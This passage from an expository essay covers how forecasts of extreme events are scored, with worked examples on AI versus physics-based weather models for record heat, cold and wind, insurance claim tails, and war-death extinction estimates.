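Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06, but most of that is unpredictable noise. The perfect forecaster's mean in those cases averages only 0.69, while the extremist's averages 3.19, which is closer to the outcomes. The reversal disappears when the noise is small enough, because a good forecaster can then predict the extremes.

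The same thing happened with real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011, made with an expanding window. One model kept its parameters and volatility constant, and another let both drift. For the middle column of the next table, Lerch and colleagues kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation.

| Current-quarter forecast | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, extreme quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
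|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, constant | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| Growth, drifting | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| Inflation, constant | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Inflation, drifting | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |

The drifting model is better on both proper scores but worse when scored only on the extreme quarters. The restricted score also produced the absurd result that all four models in the study appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

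### What weighting costs

Weighted scores do not usually make it easier to tell which of two forecasts is better. If one of them is the true distribution, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the most powerful test is the likelihood ratio test, which adds up differences in the ordinary log score over all observations. The Diebold–Mariano test on the log score uses the same sum. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations with extreme thresholds, this test detected the better forecast far more often than tests on weighted scores. In the growth and inflation data, the threshold-weighted CRPS generally gave weaker evidence than the ordinary CRPS.

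They then designed an experiment to favour weighting, with 100 observations and two forecasts that differed only above zero. When the better forecast had the lighter tail, the threshold-weighted CRPS picked it more often as the threshold rose. When the better forecast had the heavier tail, correct choices fell towards zero and wrong ones became more common. So the apparent gain in the first case may have come from a preference for light tails rather than better discrimination. Coelho found the same bias in tests of Value-at-Risk.

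### Single-number forecasts

Many weather forecasts consist of one number, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the scoring of such forecasts. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, found one. He split the squared error into two parts, one for the region below a threshold a and one for the region above it. A forecaster still minimizes the expected value of each part by stating the mean of the predictive distribution. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the upper part is

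- (x − y)² if both are above a;
- (y − a)² if only the outcome is above a, which is a miss;
- (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) if only the forecast is above a, which is a false alarm;
- zero if both are below a.

With a threshold of 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C for a day that reaches 42 °C scores 4, while a forecast of 42 °C for a day that reaches 38 °C scores 12.

Taggart tested this on 10,000 artificial cases. System A was accurate for low values and poor for high ones, while system B was equally accurate everywhere. Their mean squared errors, 4.14 and 4.02, did not differ significantly. But above a threshold of 10, A scored 3.53 and B scored 1.36.

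Selecting cases by forecast instead of by outcome can also distort a comparison, because forecasters can influence which cases are scored. Suppose an agency compares two rainfall systems only when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm or more. If one system's operators see the other's forecast, they can issue 20 mm whenever they expect to score better. If only the other system's forecasts select the cases, its operators can avoid the test by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

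### The case for physics-based models

AI weather models use decades of past weather to learn how the atmosphere changes, whereas conventional models solve physical equations. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi could forecast conditions beyond their training data. They compared these models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four systems issue one value for each place and time.

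Zhang and colleagues defined a record as a value beyond anything in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017 at the same grid cell and in the same calendar month. Counting each cell and time separately, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, but HRES had the smaller root-mean-square error on the records at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

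These errors can occur even without a cap. These AI models are trained to minimize squared or absolute errors, so their forecasts tend toward the middle of the range of possible outcomes. Suppose the true distribution of temperatures is normal with mean 38 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and a model correctly forecasts the mean every day. The days that exceed 40 °C average 41.1 °C, so the forecast is on average 3.1 °C too low on those days. On days that exceed 42 °C, it is 4.7 °C too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues prove in *Beyond the record* (2026) that an ideal mean forecast always underpredicts outcomes selected for exceeding a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

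But selection does not explain why HRES did better. A single run drawn at random from the true distribution would also be 3.1 °C too low on average on the days above 40 °C, and its root-mean-square error would be larger because of its own scatter. HRES can do better only if it forecasts higher temperatures than the ideal mean before records, the AI models forecast lower ones, or the data used to check the forecasts favour HRES.

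### One set of forecasts, three rankings

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the forecasts fixed and changed the score. Zhang also led the earlier study, and the new paper uses the same definition of a record. It compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, over land in 2022. The table pools the heat results over lead times of one to ten days.

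| Model | Records missed | False alarms among forecast records | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES forecast heat records about 50% too often. When Biegert and colleagues computed the squared error only on records that occurred, HRES generally came first for heat, cold and wind. With Taggart's score, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. False alarms, which the first calculation leaves out, made up 86% of HRES's total Taggart score for heat.

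Taggart's score is not neutral either, because it rewards forecasts of the mean, which is the target when a model is trained on squared error, and penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave might reasonably prefer HRES.

The third score fits each model's single-value forecasts to the outcomes to produce probability distributions, then applies the threshold-weighted CRPS. The fitting removes systematic errors, so the score measures how much information the forecasts contain. No model won consistently, although Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES for cold records at medium and long lead times. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same method and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including for records. Because the distributions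 are fitted to the test outcomes, these scores partly measure in-sample fit and show what a forecaster might achieve with ideal corrections.

### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

An ensemble consists of many forecasts of the same day, so forecasters don't have to choose a single number. The share of forecasts above a threshold serves as the probability of exceeding it. Two studies from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with the 50-member ensemble of ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). One was by Van Velthoven and colleagues, and the other was *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues. Both used the threshold-weighted CRPS and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

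| | Van Velthoven and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI ensembles | ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini | WeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 |
| Baseline | IFS ensemble | IFS ensemble, raw and statistically corrected |
| Records | Heat, cold and wind | Heat |
| Earlier extremes to beat | 1979–2021, same cell and month | 1979–2017, same cell, month and hour |
| Lead times | 2 to 10 days | 12 hours to 5 days |
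| Main data for checking | ERA5 | ECMWF's own analysis |

In the two-day forecasts tested by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the AI ensembles had a lower (better) threshold-weighted CRPS than the IFS ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. For wind records, three AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse. At ten days, the AI ensembles' advantage for heat records shrank to 2–10%.

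WeatherNext 2's total score for two-day heat forecasts was 21% better than the IFS ensemble's, but about 99% of that improvement came from cases in which no record occurred. On the records themselves, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. Giving low probabilities to records that don't happen takes skill, but it doesn't show that a model can predict the records that do. The evidence for that ability is stronger for cold. When temperatures fell at least two standard deviations below the old record, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was about half the IFS ensemble's.

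For heat that far beyond the record, the AI ensembles' lead grew to 55–62%. But only 28 combinations of grid cell and time reached that level, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble also forecast such events 8.3 times as often as they occurred, so its false alarms account for much of the lead.

Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the three-day Brier score for heat records by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Correcting the IFS ensemble's systematic errors with data from 2018 and 2019 improved the score by only 14%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the raw IFS ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. The corrected IFS ensemble did as well as the AI models on this measure, at 9–16%, even though its Brier score was clearly worse. It forecast records too often, which this measure doesn't penalize because it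 includes only records that occurred.

HRES predicted higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble's average for more than 80% of these records. Wessel and colleagues say this is because a single run does not shrink towards the mean. But a randomly chosen member of a well-calibrated ensemble would be hotter than the average only about half the time, so HRES must differ from the ensemble in some other way.

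### Two versions of the truth

ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis both combine observations with a weather model, so neither is a direct measurement. The two often disagree about records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the ECMWF analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

This disagreement can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the earlier test of single-value forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. Against ERA5, GraphCast's two-day forecasts of heat records had an error of 1.42 °C and HRES's had an error of 2.27 °C. Against ECMWF's analysis, the same forecasts of the same records had errors of 1.40 °C for GraphCast and 0.87 °C for HRES. Zhang and colleagues had mainly checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis, the more favourable reference for each. HRES still did better when they also checked operational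 versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against ECMWF's analysis, but that reference favours HRES.

For wind, HRES had the smallest error on actual records in every dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used. The April temperature result therefore depends heavily on the reference dataset, but the weakness of single-value AI forecasts on record winds looks more robust.

The AI ensembles' lead on heat also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. Against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had a better Brier score for records at three days than both AI models that Wessel and colleagues tested. They also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. There, WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half, and WeatherGen beat it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the advantage is real, because no AI model in the comparison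 had trained directly on the station data. But it covers only one year, and both studies use that year, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### Why past weather makes a poor baseline

These percentages measure improvement over the IFS ensemble. A simpler baseline would be climatology, the distribution of past values for each place and month. But if the analyst uses the raw past values as that distribution, any value above the largest one, and therefore any new record, has zero probability. A GEV with a negative shape parameter also has an upper limit, though usually a higher one.

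Zero is the wrong probability for a new record. In an unchanging climate, each of 44 years is equally likely to contain the highest value, so the chance that the last one beats the previous 43 is 1/44, or 2.3%. Warming raises that chance for heat records.

A forecast that always gives records a 0% chance would have an infinite log score at the first record. But because heat records made up only about 0.1% of Van Velthoven and colleagues' cases, its average Brier score would be only about 0.1% worse than that of a forecast that always gives the correct overall frequency. They rejected climatology as a baseline because it rules out every new record. An extreme-value model fitted to each place and month could give records a realistic probability, but neither study of AI ensembles includes one. It is therefore unclear how much the ten-day forecasts, where the AI models' lead over the IFS ensemble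 is smallest, add to a good statistical estimate of the risk.

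## Insurance claims: what average scores reveal about the tail

Suppose an insurer has to choose between two models for the size of injury claims of $10,000 or more. The models are identical up to $100,000, which one claim in 1,000 exceeds. Above $100,000, model A's tail exponent stays at 3, while model B's drops to 1.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim exceeds $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
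| Chance that a claim exceeds $1 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Expected cost above $1 million, per claim | $0.50 | $63 |
| Expected CRPS if model A is true | $3,000.00 | $3,000.01 |

A reinsurer that pays the part of each claim above $1 million would have to charge about 126 times as much under model B as under model A. Yet if model A is true, the expected CRPS of the two models differs by only about one cent. Their expected log scores differ by 0.00019 per claim, a gap that would reach two standard errors only after roughly 30,000 claims, about 30 of them above $100,000. Using a threshold-weighted CRPS with all the weight above $100,000 leaves the CRPS gap at one cent, because the models differ only above that threshold.

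### Why proper scores cannot separate all tails

If model B switches at $1 million instead of $100,000, the gap in expected log score shrinks to 0.0000002, but the tail exponents are still 3 and 1.5. Moving the switch further out can make the gap arbitrarily small. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that every proper score has this problem, provided the expected scores are finite.

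Their proof mixes two distributions instead of joining them at a point. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. The forecast M gives weight 1 − λ to G and a small weight λ to H. Far enough out, H dominates, so M has the tail exponent of H however small λ is. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes follow G. If M were true, then M would score at least as well as G, because the score is proper. For the same reason, H would score at least as well as M if H were true. Combining the two inequalities gives

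S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

The last bracket is a fixed number, so the right-hand side goes to zero as λ does. For the log score and pure Pareto distributions with exponents 3 and 1.5, the bracket is 0.307. A forecast with λ = 0.001 therefore scores at most 0.0003 worse than the true distribution.

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, had already proved this for the CRPS and its weighted versions. They kept the true distribution up to a high point u and replaced everything above it with a lighter tail. This changes the expected CRPS by at most

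2 × P(Y > u)² × E(Y − u | Y > u)

which goes to zero as u rises if the mean is finite. Suppose model B is true and the insurer uses model A. The chance of exceeding u = $100,000 is 0.001 and the mean excess is $200,000, so the bound is 40 cents. The actual gap is one cent again, because the expected CRPS gap between two distributions is the same whichever of them is true. An insurer could thus underestimate its largest costs by a factor of 126 and lose a cent on its score.

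The CRPS can also give the same score to forecasts that are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose claims follow a GPD with scale 1 and shape 0.1, so the 1-in-1,000 level is 10. A forecast with scale 2 and shape 0.2 puts that level at 30, while one with scale 0.3 and shape 0.03 puts it at 2.3. By Taillardat and colleagues' formula, both have an expected CRPS of 0.79. The true distribution scores 0.58, so the CRPS shows that both forecasts are poor, but not which one underestimates large claims and could bankrupt the insurer.

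Some forecasts with the wrong exponent do score badly. If model A is true, a pure Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 from $10,000 upwards has an expected log score 0.19 per claim worse than model A's, a gap that a few dozen claims could reveal. But the whole gap comes from claims below $100,000. Above that level, the wrong model scores slightly better because its density is higher there. Whether an average score rejects a bad tail model can therefore depend on how well the model fits ordinary claims.

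### Scoring the exponent itself, or using many scores

The insurer could instead ask forecasters for only the tail exponent and score that number. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no score makes the true exponent the uniquely best answer. Suppose one did, and let the outcomes come from a mixture of two distributions with exponents 3 and 1.5. As the share of the second distribution rises from 0 to 1, the difference in expected score between the answers "3" and "1.5" changes linearly from favouring "3" to favouring "1.5", so the two must tie at some share in between. But the mixture has an exponent of 1.5 at every share above zero, so "1.5" should win there, which contradicts the tie.

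The same argument rules out a score for the upper limit of a distribution, such as the highest possible temperature at a weather station. Adding VaR made it possible to score expected shortfall, but Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite set of additional quantities makes it possible to score the tail exponent.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that it doesn't help to apply many proper scores and look at the largest gap among them, in the hope that at least one will expose a bad tail. Suppose the largest gap stays above some fixed amount for every forecast with too heavy a tail. These forecasts include mixtures with a tiny λ, so by the inequality above, the bracket on its right-hand side must be infinite for the collection of scores as a whole. For scores such as the CRPS, whose gap is the same whichever of the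 two distributions is true, every forecast with too heavy a tail would then be rated infinitely bad. The insurer could not use the collection to rank these forecasts, because a slightly heavy tail would score as badly as an extremely heavy one.

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users rarely need the exponent itself. They need a high quantile or an expected shortfall, which proper scores can assess. The 1-in-10,000 claim is $215,000 under model A and $464,000 under model B, and the quantile loss can compare those forecasts. But exceedances are scarce, as Bauer and Coelho found for bank losses. Even 30,000 claims should include only about three above the correct level.

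### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail of each forecast directly, with two diagnostics above a high threshold t. The first is the occurrence ratio, which compares the number of exceedances with the number forecast:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ [1 − Fᵢ(t)]

The second concerns severity. Each outcome y above t has a position within the forecast's tail,

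z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

and these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the positions approach an even spread as t rises towards the largest possible outcome.

An insurer needs both checks if its forecasts differ from claim to claim. If the forecasts varied as much as the actual risk but were unrelated to it, the total number of exceedances would be right on average. But the largest claims would come mostly from risky cases that the insurer had not recognized, so they would be much larger than forecast. Allen and colleagues prove that a correct occurrence ratio in the limit is enough for an insurer that uses one fixed distribution for all claims.

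Suppose model B is true, the insurer forecasts with model A, and there are 30,000 claims. About 30 should exceed $100,000, as forecast. But 32% of those, or nine or ten claims, should fall in the top tenth of model A's tail, where model A predicts 10%, or three claims. About 240 claims would exceed a threshold of $50,000, but only 11% of them would fall in the top tenth, which is hard to tell from 10%. Probably at most one claim would exceed a threshold of $1 million. The check works well only with a threshold near $100,000, where the models start to differ, and the insurer doesn't know that point in advance. If the models started to differ at $10 million, no threshold would reveal it. Tail calibration can therefore uncover errors within the range of the data that an average score hides, but it doesn't overcome the impossibility result.

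Allen and colleagues found such an error in forecasts of daily rainfall at 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather ensemble with two statistical models, one using a logistic distribution, which has an exponential tail, and the other a GEV. They fitted both to 20 years of retrospective forecasts and evaluated them on 81,548 forecasts for 2017 and 2018. The logistic model's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, and both tests decisively rejected it at thresholds of 10 and 15 mm.

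The GEV version did far better, though its results also changed with the threshold. The p-values for severity were 0.00 at 5 mm, 0.01 at 10 mm and 0.83 at 15 mm, while those for occurrence at the same thresholds were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04. These p-values are probably too small, because the tests assume the forecasts are independent, but the same storms hit nearby stations.

Nobody can check the limit itself, and recent work has largely set it aside. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, fix the threshold in advance at a level that matters to the user, such as the level at which an insurer's reinsurance starts. They use held-out data to correct first the forecast probability of an exceedance and then the positions z. On eight public data sets, this improved overall calibration at the threshold, with some trade-offs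 in proper scores and in calibration across the whole distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found a similar trade-off for British wind speeds when they penalized tail errors during training. Calibration at a fixed threshold can be tested, but calibration at $1 million does not guarantee calibration at $10 million.

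Like the coverage tests for VaR, these checks don't rank forecasts, and an insurer can pass them while ignoring everything it knows about the claimant. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by this information and repeating the checks in each group. A forecast that passes in more detailed groups is better informed, but this method can't rank two forecasts that both fail.

### Scoring ratios of the largest claims

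A ranking is the aim of Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*. They sort the n claims, divide each of the k largest by the next one down, the (k + 1)-th largest, and average a proper score over these ratios:

Sₖ(F) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ S(F, Y₍ᵢ₎ / Y₍ₖ₊₁₎)

Here Y₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest claim. If the claims have a power-law tail and the threshold Y₍ₖ₊₁₎ is high enough, the ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 and has the same exponent as the claims. In the main version of the method, F is the Pareto distribution with a model's limiting exponent rather than the model itself, which is how the method avoids the impossibility result. Model B is represented by a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 throughout, so the distance to its switching point no longer affects its score.

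With the log score, the method leads to a standard estimator of the shape parameter. The density of a ratio r under a Pareto distribution with shape ξ is (1/ξ)r^(−1/ξ − 1), so the average log score is

log ξ + (1 + 1/ξ)H, where H = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ log(Y₍ᵢ₎ / Y₍ₖ₊₁₎)

Its derivative with respect to ξ is 1/ξ − H/ξ², which is zero at ξ = H, so the best-scoring shape is H, the Hill estimator. For example, if the five largest claims are $500,000, $200,000, $150,000, $120,000 and $100,000, and k = 4, the ratios of the first four to the fifth are 5, 2, 1.5 and 1.2. Their logarithms average 0.72, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1.4.

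The claims affect this score only through H, so the Hill estimate alone determines how a given set of Pareto models ranks by log score.

The method needs a lot of data. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated claims with a true shape of 1 and scored candidates with shapes 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 claims, the true shape did not reliably rank first, even at high thresholds. With 100,000 claims from a Fréchet distribution, it ranked first in all 100 simulations at every threshold they tested. With 100,000 claims from a Burr distribution, which approaches its power law more slowly, it ranked first consistently only at high thresholds.

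### Five models of American injury claims

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger then applied the method to 1,340 American claims for bodily injury in car accidents, which the Insurance Research Council collected in 2002. They compared five Pareto distributions, each with a different shape, and averaged the log scores over every k from 10 to 335, a range in which the scores were fairly stable.

| Shape ξ | Tail exponent κ | Rank, all claims |
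|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | Joint 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 2 |

By the formula above, shapes 0.8 and 1 tie when H is 0.89, so the average Hill estimate must be close to that. The tie matters to an insurer because the average claim above a threshold is five times the threshold if the shape is 0.8, but infinite if the shape is 1, and then no premium would be high enough. The confidence intervals for the difference between the two scores mostly included zero, so we can't tell from these claims whether the expected cost is finite.

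The ranking of shapes was broadly the same for men and women. But among claimants without a lawyer, a shape of 0.5 scored best and 0.3 became competitive. The formula implies a Hill estimate between about 0.38 and 0.63 for this group. A lighter tail is plausible because people with small claims are less likely to hire a lawyer. An insurer that used the overall ranking for these claims would overstate the risk of very large ones.

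Bladt and Øhlenschlæger scored the models on all 1,340 claims, with none held out, and used the same scores to choose the range of k. They fixed the five shapes in advance instead of estimating them, which limits overfitting, but picking the best of five by log score is a coarse form of maximum likelihood. The ranking therefore describes how well each model fits the claims of 2002. Testing whether the same shape forecasts well would require later claims.

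### Thresholds and power laws

The choice of k can also bring the original problem back. Suppose model B is true and the insurer has 1,340 claims. With k = 100, the threshold is typically about $24,000, and nearly all the ratios come from the range where the exponent is 3. The expected Hill estimate is then 0.34, although the true shape is 0.67, so the insurer would usually choose model A. A threshold above $100,000 would fix this, but only one or two claims would exceed it. The method is guaranteed to give the right answer only as k grows while the share k/n shrinks to zero, and an insurer with a fixed set of claims can't raise k without raising k/n.

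Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also describe a version that scores each model's own distribution above the threshold instead of its Pareto limit. This is fairer to model B, which makes the same predictions as model A up to $100,000. But it tests only the fit above the chosen threshold, and the gap between the two models is small again.

The method also assumes a power-law tail. Insurers often model claims with the lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so its shape parameter is zero. If claims are lognormal and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected Hill estimate is 0.71 for the largest 10% of claims, 0.51 for the largest 1% and still 0.42 for the largest 0.1%. An insurer that scored only Pareto models on these claims would find a clear best model at each threshold, but all of them would be wrong about the far tail. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger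 checked the power-law assumption with a quantile plot, which was nearly straight, but the plot covers only claims already observed.

Dividing claims by the threshold also removes all information about how often they exceed it. Two insurers that agree on the exponent get the same score even if one expects ten times as many large claims as the other. The occurrence ratio would reveal an error in the expected number, so an insurer that ranks models by claim-to-threshold ratios still needs to count its large claims.

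## War deaths and language-model failures: forecasts beyond the tested range

Some forecasts of extreme events can be checked against data. An insurer that waits long enough will see some claims above $1 million, and researchers could test AI weather models on heat beyond their training data because such heat had already occurred. Other forecasts concern events that nobody has seen, or that would take far more data to observe than anyone has collected. Examples include the chance that a war kills everyone, and how often a language model will give dangerous answers in a billion conversations when its developer has tested a thousand.

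### 111 curves for the worst years of war

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Vasco Grilo, 2024) estimates the yearly probability of extinction from the share of the world's population that conflicts killed in each year from 1400 to 2000. The median yearly share was 0.03% and the highest was 0.99%. Extinction would mean a share of 100%, about 100 times the highest value in the data.

Grilo used a software package to fit 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years, about 60 in all. The package draws a histogram of the data and ranks the distributions by the sum of squared differences between their densities and the heights of the bars. Grilo's rule for choosing the number of bars gives eight for 60 values. The table shows R², which rescales this error so that 1 is a perfect fit, and the yearly probability that conflicts kill at least the stated share of humanity. The last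 three rows summarize all the fits, separately for each column.

| Distribution | R² | At least 1% | At least 10% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 0.637 | 0.64% | 10⁻¹⁴% | 0 |
| Generalized Pareto (GPD) | 0.699 | 1.84% | 0.25% | 0.035% |
| Median of all fits | 0.556 | 0.52% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all fits | 0.501 | 1.35% | 0.70% | 0.59% |
| 95th percentile of all fits | 0.704 | 7.17% | 5.89% | 4.92% |

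The extinction probabilities run from zero to about 5% a year, and R² does little to narrow the range. The GPD has one of the best values of R² and implies extinction about once in 2,900 years. The Pareto fits slightly worse and gives a probability so small that the computer rounds it to zero. (A power law would not normally fall so fast. The software's version can also shift sideways, and here the fitted curve is practically an exponential.)

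The ranking doesn't show which curve is right above 1%, because all eight bars lie below that level. A curve can take any course between 1% and 100% without changing its distance from the bars, just as two claim models can agree up to $100,000 and differ enormously above it. The ranking is also unreliable near the edge of the data. Grilo notes that the GPD looks like a much worse fit than the Pareto on a graph, despite its higher R². The fitted GPD implies that conflicts killed more than 1% of humanity in about 11 of the 601 years, but the data contain no such year. This mismatch barely affects the squared error, which leaves out any probability a curve places beyond the last bar.

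Humanity's survival is one more check on these estimates. At an extinction risk of 5% a year, the chance of surviving all 601 years would be about 4 in 100 trillion, so Grilo rightly rejects the highest estimates. But at the GPD's 0.035%, the chance would be 81%. The record, which only survivors can examine, therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the true figure is 0.035% or a million times smaller.

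Because the 111 fits varied so much, Grilo put more weight on a second method, which fits a Pareto line to ever smaller groups of the worst years. The answer falls steeply as the group shrinks:

- With the worst 48% of years, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 8,000.
- With only the years above 0.1%, it is about 1 in 100,000.
- With the worst 32 years, it is about 1 in 110 billion.

Grilo prefers the last figure, arguing that the far tail matters most for extinction and that 32 data points feel like enough. But the worst years all date from the first half of the 17th century, and the Thirty Years' War covered 31 calendar years of that period (1618 to 1648), so the 32 points may come almost entirely from one war.

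The death tolls for the worst years are doubtful. Historical records miss many deaths, so Grilo scaled the totals up, by a factor of nearly 12 for 1630. The factors rest on estimates by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called his estimates little better than a guess. After scaling, war deaths reach about 0.6% or more of the world's population in 30 of the years. Together, that would be at least 18% of the world's population, which is hard to believe. Without the scaling, the worst years would be those of the two world wars, and the fitted tail would be different.

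Grilo says the curve drops steeply above 0.1% of the world's population because deaths cannot exceed the whole population. But that limit is 1,000 times higher than the point where the curve bends, so it can hardly be the cause. Grilo answers the objection that weapons have changed by saying that they also improved between 1400 and 2000. But nuclear weapons existed for only the last 56 of those years.

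An analyst could backtest all these curves by fitting them to the years before 1900 and scoring them on the 20th century. This would show whether they forecast wars of a familiar size, but the test years would contain nothing above 1%.

### Forecasts of war deaths with an answer

Forecasts of ordinary wars can be checked within months. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a research project based in Oslo and Uppsala, asked teams to forecast monthly deaths in conflicts that involve at least one government. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the 24 entries from 13 teams. Each entry covers whole countries, squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East, or both. A forecast consists of up to 1,000 draws from a predictive distribution.

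The teams first made backtests for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. They then forecast July 2024 to June 2025. Randahl and Vegelius (2024) explain in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* that the teams submitted these forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organizers stored them until the outcomes were known. Unlike the backtests, these forecasts could not be influenced by knowledge of later events.

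The main score is the CRPS. The table gives it for four simple benchmarks at country level.

| Benchmark forecast | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same as the last known month | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| The country's last 12 months | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
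| 20 years of data from all countries | 23.6 | 22.5 | 31.4 | 86.6 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

Always forecasting zero gives a CRPS equal to the average number of deaths, so the first row also shows how violent each year was. The 12-month benchmark was best in five of the six years, but in 2022 it did worse than always forecasting zero.

The error of 679 in the second row comes from carrying the deaths of October 2022 forward through all of 2023. Actual deaths averaged 53.5 per country and month, so nearly all of the error must come from forecasting too many. From 2018 to 2022 the benchmark's error averaged 54.0, lower than the all-zero forecast's 57.5, but including 2023 puts it last over the six years by a wide margin.

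Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, entered models for the smaller squares. The models first estimate the chance of any deaths in a square, then the distribution of the number of deaths if there are any. The team tuned them once, on data up to October 2017, before the test years. The main model beat the all-zero forecast every year. The gain was 0.014 deaths per square per month in 2018, or 10% of the score, and 0.010 in 2022, or less than 1%, because the score itself had risen almost ninefold. The model apparently forecast some of the routine violence but very little of the extra killing in 2022. Across the six years, its CRPS had a correlation of 0.99998 with the number of deaths, so the score depends far more on how violent a year was than on how good the model is.

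Reports on the forecasts for the true future put different models first. In February 2025, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that the 12-month benchmark led at both levels. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models ranked first among all contributions for the small squares. The benchmark was not a contribution, so this ranking doesn't show that their models beat it.

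Even a clear win in the challenge would be little evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophic wars. The challenge's version of the log score sorts outcomes into 11 ranges, the highest being "more than 1,000 deaths", so forecasts of 2,000 and 2 million can score the same. With 1,000 draws, a forecaster also cannot express a probability between zero and 1 in 1,000. The deadliest conflicts in the test also kill far fewer people than extinction would. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests another model of conflict deaths, counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, the most in any country, or about one death for every 140,000 people in the world.

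### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

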